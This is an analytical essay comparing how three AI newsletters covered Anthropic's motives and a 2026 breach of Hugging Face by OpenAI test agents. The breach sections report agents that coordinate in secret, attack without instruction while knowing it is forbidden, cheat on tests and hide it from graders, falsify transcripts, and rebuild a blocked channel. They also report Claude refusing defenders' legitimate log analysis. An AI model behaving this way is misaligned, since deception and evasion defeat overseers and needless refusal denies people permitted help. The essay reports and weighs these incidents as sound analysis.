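Anthropic has a safety rationale. If the main danger is recursive self-improvement, it makes sense to limit how much a powerful model can help with AI research. But Anthropic uses its own models to speed up its own research, as Clark had said in the October essay. A limit that slows everyone's research except Anthropic's does little to reduce the danger, and it considerably strengthens Anthropic's lead. This is Ng's best evidence, but it concerns a company's terms of service rather than a regulation, so it doesn't show regulatory capture.

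The actual regulation hurt Anthropic by taking its best public model off the market while leaving its rivals' models alone. Ng opposed the order and did not think Anthropic had built "anything like a bomb", but he argued that a company that markets its product through fear makes export controls on that product more likely. He quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had mocked Anthropic for announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters. Ng offered no evidence that Anthropic's marketing influenced the Commerce Department. If it did, the harm to Anthropic counts against the idea of a sophisticated strategy.

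Ng expected other countries to respond by investing in open-source models, as China had invested more in its chip industry after America restricted its access. He may be right, but this is also the outcome that would most help the businesses he runs.

The Center for AI Safety led two successive issues of its newsletter with the story. Issue 75, on 17 June, was called "Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it", and its subtitle listed an item on Anthropic's proposal that the whole industry slow down together. By issue 76, on 6 July, the government had lifted the restrictions and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6. Ng does not mention the proposed slowdown in his letter. It is relevant to his charge because a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would not normally offer to hold back itself.

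The government gave its new power back within four weeks, contrary to Clark's warning in Import AI 375 about governments and power. But it had shown every AI company that it could take that power again.

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a new website published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

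The signatories include people who rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, also signed. Ng's name is not on the published list.

The Center for AI Safety spelled out the accusations in its announcement. Constantin (2026) reported three in *‘Not a safe AI company’*: that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

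The last accusation is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, since he thinks Anthropic wants rules that are too strict and the Center thinks it wants rules that are too weak. The phrase "self-serving regulation" covers both complaints, which may be why supporters and opponents of AI laws signed the same sentence. A company could want rules that are light on itself and heavy on others, but critics would need to identify those rules. The changes Anthropic sought to SB 1047 fit the Center's accusation better, but they would have eased the requirements on Anthropic's competitors as much as on Anthropic.

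The Center for AI Safety described its part in the statement differently in different places. On the statement's website, its involvement shows only in the contact addresses and in Hendrycks's name at the end of the list. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said that it had "joined" a coalition in signing. It was franker with its subscribers in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which said that the statement "was led by CAIS".

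That is a real disclosure, and it comes in the story's second paragraph, but it could have been clearer. The headline doesn't name the accuser, and the introduction mentions "a public statement" without attributing it. A subscriber who read only those would think the newsletter was reporting outside criticism. Hiscott and Hendrycks also wrote that the statement "highlighted" Anthropic's risk-taking, which presents the accusation as fact.

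Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, handles a similar conflict of interest better. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) disclosed above the first paragraph that his fiancé works at Anthropic. None of the three newsletters routinely includes such a simple disclosure.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson defended Anthropic's approach after the listing, saying the company wanted to prove that careful development can succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. The article also reports that the prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves against lawsuits.

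None of the four items in Import AI issue 482, from the same autumn, is about the statement or the stock-market filing. Readers can't infer much from this, because American securities law limits what a company's executives may say publicly around a share sale. Clark would have had a legal reason to avoid both subjects even if he had wanted to answer his critics.

### What Anthropic's preferred rules would cost

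The charge of regulatory capture holds only if Anthropic's preferred rules would burden its rivals more than Anthropic itself. Some, but not all, of its positions meet that condition.

| Anthropic's position | Cost to rivals | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish safety information | Low for big companies; SB 53's main duties spare small ones | Low, because it already publishes much of this |
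| Strict controls on chip exports to China | High for Chinese developers | Very low |
| Refusing to oppose limits on open-weight models | Potentially high for anyone who releases or builds on them | Very low, because its own models are closed |
| An industry-wide slowdown | Delay, and less chance to catch up | Delay and lost revenue, but it keeps its position |
| A federal law that overrides state laws | Probably a saving | Probably a saving |

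The charge of regulatory capture is weakest when applied to transparency, the one thing Clark asked for in the October essay. Transparency is unlikely to destroy Anthropic's competitors, because the largest of them can easily afford to publish a report.

The charge is strongest on open-weight models. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict them, and Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Restrictions would remove cheap alternatives to Anthropic's products. But Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models, and both signed, so commercial interest alone does not explain Anthropic's refusal. Declining to sign a letter against restrictions is also different from lobbying for them. Huang had a commercial interest too, since people who run open-weight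 models need chips.

The slowdown is harder to classify. If everyone slows down, a company near the front gives up revenue but also keeps rivals from overtaking it. Much would depend on the terms, especially whether companies that are behind could catch up before the limits applied to them.

Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state laws in 2025. But by October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic had leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have preempted so much state law. This supports the Center's complaint about weak rules. It does little to support Sacks's, since he also wanted relief from state laws, and start-ups would also get that relief.

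On this evidence, Anthropic favours some rules that would help it against particular competitors, above all Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models. There is much less support for the broader claim that it invented or exaggerated the danger to get such rules. Clark was already worrying about the boat in 2016, when he had no company to protect. Still, a sincere belief can be convenient, and people tend to examine convenient beliefs less carefully.

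### What an author's interest can and cannot show

Clark's stake of about $20 billion gives readers a reason to check what he writes, though it doesn't make any of it false. The stake should count for more when an argument relies more on his word. Anyone can watch the recording of the boat race, but very few people can check how often Claude behaves as if it knows it is a tool, so readers have more reason to consider Clark's interest there, at least until someone outside Anthropic repeats the test. His interest may also affect which papers he picks for Import AI. That is harder to spot because readers don't see the papers he leaves out.

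Clark also argues from motive at one point. In the October essay he wrote, without naming anyone, that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool. Neither his remark nor Sacks's shows whether AI is dangerous.

The same test applies to Ng. His complaint about Fable 5 rests on Anthropic's terms and on a policy that Anthropic publicly reversed, so its merit doesn't depend on his investments. The complaint also went against his own indirect interest in Anthropic, through Amazon. Earlier in 2026, he made a claim about motive, writing that lobbyists had worked intensely for years to pass AI laws for regulatory capture or to suppress open source. To judge that claim, however, readers need to know which lobbyists backed which laws, and they have reason to remember Ng's own stake in open models.

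The Center for AI Safety depends on donors, and issue 66 of its newsletter carried a fundraising appeal just below the introduction. Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, signed the November statement. These facts are reasons to look closely at why the Center singled out Anthropic when, according to the statement, its rivals are racing too. They don't affect whether Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause. Readers can check that themselves by comparing the versions of Anthropic's published safety policy from before and after February 2026.

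## The 2026 Hugging Face breach in the three newsletters

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The agents had separate tasks, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and none of them alerted a human.

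The disputes over SB 1047 and Anthropic's motives were mostly about what AI might do in the future. AI agents had actually carried out this breach, as both companies confirmed, but the newsletters still drew very different lessons from it, partly because of timing. The Batch first covered the breach in late July, when few people outside OpenAI knew that the agents had cooperated. OpenAI described the cooperation at a conference on 5 August. By the end of the month it had published a full report, and so had METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI.

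### Ng's case for open-weight models

Hugging Face's security team asked Anthropic's Claude models to analyse the logs of the attack, and the models refused. The logs contained attack code, and the guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

Ng (2026) discussed this in his next letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He wrote that a closed model had carried out the attack, and that an open model had helped the defence after other closed models had failed to. AI companies, he noted, had promoted closed models with strong guardrails as the safe choice. Because the open model ran in-house, Hugging Face also didn't have to send sensitive logs to another company. Ng concluded that openness makes AI safer.

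The episode supports part of this. The guardrails hindered the defender and did nothing to stop the attack, since OpenAI had turned many of them off. But a model that never refuses defenders will also help attackers, and one successful defence can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Developers can also help defenders while keeping their models closed, by vetting them in advance and relaxing the guardrails for them. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme of this kind.

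Ng also compared AI models to hammers, which do good or harm depending mainly on how responsibly people use them. He had used a similar comparison to argue against SB 1047. The breach doesn't fit the comparison well, because although OpenAI's researchers were careless, the agents themselves chose Hugging Face as the target.

The letter doesn't mention that GLM 5.2 is Chinese, a fact Forlini (2026) put in the headline *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. The model's origin mattered politically because, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* noted, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

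In the next issue of The Batch, *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Ng added that his team had asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had just released. Neither would finish the check, but two Chinese open-weight models did. Ng's letter also publicizes OpenWorker, but other developers can easily repeat the test. A staff item in the same issue reported that Anthropic's newer Opus 5 allowed users to scan code for vulnerabilities, so at least one closed model was already becoming less restrictive.

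The staff concluded that "nothing here was autonomous in a way that was completely uncontrollable". People had trained the models to find security flaws, pointed them at a hacking test and removed safeguards, and in the staff's view whoever does that "owns what happens next". That claim about responsibility is hard to dispute. The breach also fell short of full loss of control, because Hugging Face shut the agents out after two days.

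But OpenAI had already failed once to correct the agents. In early July, it revoked their access after they caused an outage on its systems, and their message board came down. They built another within days, as the Center for AI Safety reported in issue 79 of its newsletter. The Batch's staff wrote their verdict before OpenAI made these events public.

### The Halloween issue

The Batch covered the breach again in October in an item called "Dawn of the Agents". It has the four headings of the Halloween format: "The fear", "Horror stories", "How scared should you be" and "Facing the fear".

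These headings affect how a reader weighs the evidence. Under "The fear", the staff describe agents that come back to life when someone kills them, spread from machine to machine and obey nobody. Few people who worry about loss of control would describe the agents of 2026 this way. Next to this description, the real incidents under "Horror stories" look mild, although they include break-ins by models from several companies. The third heading is about how frightened to be, when the more useful question is what the agents could do next time. The fourth calls for a remedy, so the format has no place for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

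The Batch reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised the intrusion as unethical and out of bounds, and went ahead anyway. It also gave a new account of their purpose. According to this account, most of the agents had already obtained the test answers by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grading worked so that they could hide the cheating from a check that the grader didn't perform. In the summer, both The Batch and the AI Safety Newsletter had written that the agents wanted the answers.

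The staff recommended better engineering and safety practices "rather than a pause in AI development". Their best evidence was OpenAI's statement that monitors of the models' reasoning would have flagged the breach more than a day in advance. OpenAI had not used these monitors on its deliberately lax tests. If OpenAI is right, an existing precaution would have been enough this time.

However, the estimate is OpenAI's own and was made after the event. The agents were also learning to falsify records of what they had done, and had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI slowed its research while it improved its security, so the choice between engineering and a pause is less sharp than the item suggests.

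### Import AI on cooperation and self-sacrifice

The agents' cooperation itself frightened Clark (2026), who wrote in *Import AI 471*, published on 31 August, that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". The agents had used messages to form a collective, and some had then risked failing their own tests to help it. Clark argued that people find both things hard, while AI systems may be better at them and are certainly much faster.

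He quoted Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage describes how far Cotra thought the agents had got towards a takeover that would begin with the AI company itself. It isn't the probability of a takeover.

The published details make the self-sacrifice look less selfless than Clark suggested. According to Axios, the agents recruited for risky experiments were those that had already seen forbidden answers or were close to the end of their runs. One wrote that its own utility might already be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." These agents had little left to lose, but that hardly makes them less dangerous, since an opponent that readily gives up its members is hard to deter whatever its reasons.

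There are better reasons to doubt that the agents were unusually good at coordination. In issue 80, the Center for AI Safety reported that some agents got in each other's way and some declined to join the attack. The agents also ran on only a few OpenAI models, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how systems from different companies would behave towards each other.

Issue 80 also covered a dispute over how people described the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose account Clark had recommended, called them a "civilization" and described some as "giddy with excitement". The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that they experience nothing and cannot truly sacrifice themselves. The newsletter answered that their behaviour could pose a severe risk whether or not they were conscious. That seems right, and it also applies to Clark's argument, which depends only on how the agents behaved.

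### The AI Safety Newsletter on Congress and the White House

The AI Safety Newsletter covered the breach in three successive issues and gave much more space to the government's actions than the other two newsletters did. In the first, issue 78 of 4 August, Center for AI Safety staff argued that making computers secure enough to contain capable AI would probably take years. They wrote that AI was improving much faster than that, so more escapes were likely unless companies deliberately slowed down.

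Anthropic's response to its own incidents counts somewhat against this. It cut all its internal tests off from the live internet until it could rely on its monitoring, and cutting them off did not take years. But OpenAI had also believed that its agents were cut off, and disconnection can't protect anyone from agents that need the internet to do their work, as many commercial agents do.

Issue 79, two weeks later, described the reaction in Washington. Members of Congress led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. Casar also asked the Speaker of the House to schedule hearings with AI companies' chief executives.

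The same issue reported on a new White House framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review a model's hacking abilities before release. Officials had briefed the companies on the framework but did not plan to publish it, and Senate Democrats and a conservative think tank were pressing for more openness. This newsletter was the most useful of the three for readers who wanted to know what the government might do next.

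It was less reliable on the AI Kill Switch Act, which issue 79 presented as a response to the recent events. The bill, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House, would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The Batch had already reported that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The sponsors cited the breach when they introduced the bill on 23 July, so it may have affected the timing, but they had not written the bill in response to it.

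The Batch also noted that the bill required companies to report incidents only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test, so a company might argue that it would not have to report a similar breach.

### What the newsletters left out

The table compares the newsletters' main items on the breach.

| Fact | The Batch | Import AI 471 | AI Safety Newsletter 78–80 |
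|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models refused to help Hugging Face | Yes in July, no at Halloween | No | No |
| Claude models had also broken into three organisations | Yes, at Halloween | No | Yes |
| Some agents risked their own results for the group | Yes, at Halloween | Yes | Yes |
| Members of Congress responded | Yes, in July | No | Yes |
| OpenAI limited the outside investigation | No | No | No |

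The AI Safety Newsletter's omission of the refusals is the most serious, because Issue 78 also discussed whether open-weight models help defenders. It argued that attackers generally have the advantage, using the example of a deadly pathogen that could kill many people before anyone developed a vaccine. It did not mention that Hugging Face, the victim in its lead story, had just defended itself with an open-weight model.

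Issue 80 made the argument better, with an example from hacking. Researchers in Taiwan had found that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used AI to more than double their attacks. The hackers mostly used DeepSeek, a cheap model with weak guardrails, but some groups had also used Claude Code and ChatGPT successfully.

Clark left out two facts that embarrassed his employer: Claude was the model that refused to help Hugging Face, and Claude models had broken into other organisations. His item was short and about something else, so he may not have thought them relevant. Still, a reader who relied on Import AI would have thought the story was only about OpenAI.

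At least one omission did not help Ng's argument. The Halloween item mentions only that Hugging Face "used AI" to analyse the attack, leaving out the fact on which he had based his July letter.

None of these items described how limited the outside investigation was. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site, and OpenAI restricted them to the attack on Hugging Face, excluding the agents' earlier attempts to escape their test environment. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that much of the commentary focused on these limits. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the data, and those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Clark and the Center for AI Safety both relied on the findings, and issue 80 called the investigation "independent" without qualification.

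### Clark's forecast and Ng's dismissal

Clark already expected AI systems to need much less human involvement soon. In *Import AI 455* on 4 May, Clark (2026) estimated about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help, and a 30% chance for 2027.

Clark argued that most AI research is engineering, and that AI was quickly mastering the engineering. On a widely used test of real programming problems, the best score had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The tasks that models could complete about half the time had grown from ones that take a skilled person 30 seconds in 2022 to ones that take around 12 hours. AI was still worse than people at some of the research itself. When models tried to improve smaller models by further training, they achieved about half the improvement that human researchers had. Clark considered 2027 less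 likely because he thought AI could not yet produce radical new ideas.

That reason had weakened by the autumn. In May, his examples of AI creativity included an attempt to solve about 700 open mathematical problems. It yielded 13 solutions, and the mathematicians involved found only one of them interesting. In his IMF lecture on 17 October, he cited AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and on the Jacobian conjecture.

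Clark also explained why automated research could lead to loss of control. If a method of keeping AI systems aligned with people's intentions is 99.9% accurate and each system trains the next, the accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500, assuming nobody corrects the errors. The breach is relevant because it showed agents inside an AI company cooperating for weeks before anyone noticed.

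At the IMF, Clark spoke mainly about how humanity could share the benefits of AI, and he told subscribers that he would cover the risks in later issues. Only seven weeks earlier, he had written about losing a conflict with machines. His choice of topic seems to count against the idea that Anthropic's strategy is to frighten officials into passing laws, since he was addressing a hall full of finance officials. But a company would also want to talk about benefits a month before selling shares to the public.

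Ng dismissed extinction warnings as science fiction on 17 September, between the breach and the lecture, but he was responding to an Anthropic researcher's resignation rather than the breach. The researcher had resigned on 8 September with a post that accused the company of gambling with people's lives and reached 150 million views. Issue 81 of the AI Safety Newsletter covered the resignation under the headline "Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye". Ng thought the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as he had argued since 2023.

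Constantin reported that The Next Web found imitation rather than coordination in the wave of posts that followed. Constantin pointed out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control among the risks of advanced models, alongside the engineering risks that Ng takes seriously. Its inclusion shows that European legislators thought loss of control was worth planning for, but doesn't show how likely it is.

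### Facts, forecasts and remedies

The newsletters mostly agree about what the agents did. By October even The Batch, whose founder is the most sceptical of the three publishers, accepted that the agents had cooperated, broken into another company and recognised that they shouldn't do so. The newsletters disagree about other factual questions, such as whether anyone organised the alarm in September and whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. On the second question, each side so far has little more than a few cases as evidence.

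The newsletters disagree more about what comes next. The Batch expects ordinary security and better training to keep up with more capable agents, while Clark and the Center for AI Safety expect the agents to get ahead. Clark's forecast about automated research has a deadline. He wrote that if it hasn't come true by the end of 2028, current methods probably have some fundamental deficiency. Ng's estimate of one extinction in 10 million centuries has no such test. The two forecasts are compatible, since AI could automate research without killing anyone, and the dispute is over whether people would stay in control of the process.

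Clark is closer to Ng on remedies than his forecasts suggest. His item on the breach proposed no remedies, but in issue 456 he had agreed with proposals from the Institute for Law & AI for transparency, reporting to government, outside audits and whistleblower protection, while warning that governments might expand such powers. The Center for AI Safety goes much further and wants a collective slowdown. Ng conceded in *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place* that lobbyists for regulation now had "a legitimate risk" to point to, but he still thought no regulation was often better than too much.

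The newsletters may partly agree on liability. Ng had opposed SB 1047 partly because it would have held developers responsible for what other people did with their models. In this case OpenAI was running the agents itself, so The Batch could blame the company without abandoning that objection. The Batch didn't say whether OpenAI should have to pay for the damage.

### Whether officials responded to the newsletters

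Officials responded to the breach quickly. Besides the letters from Congress, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed documents from OpenAI. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing. The Batch and the AI Safety Newsletter report these actions without attributing any of them to a newsletter, and the Kill Switch Act was drafted before any of the three newsletters covered the breach. All of the coverage therefore remains at the lowest level of influence, publication.

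In one case, politics influenced a newsletter. Ng's July letter quoted David Sacks, who had complained that America only made itself less competitive by limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

Clark's forecast of automated research spread the furthest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) opened with the forecast three days after issue 455 appeared. Axios had also spoken to Clark and received an early copy of the research agenda of the Anthropic Institute, which he leads, so the newsletter was only one of its sources for the forecast.

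Supporters of open-weight models may even have lost ground in Washington after Ng's letter. The White House framework at first exempted these models, but on 12 August WIRED reported a plan to include them once they matched the abilities of the best closed models. Ng had written at the end of July that supporters had largely won on social media, but that the battle was "far from won in Washington, D.C., and in state houses".
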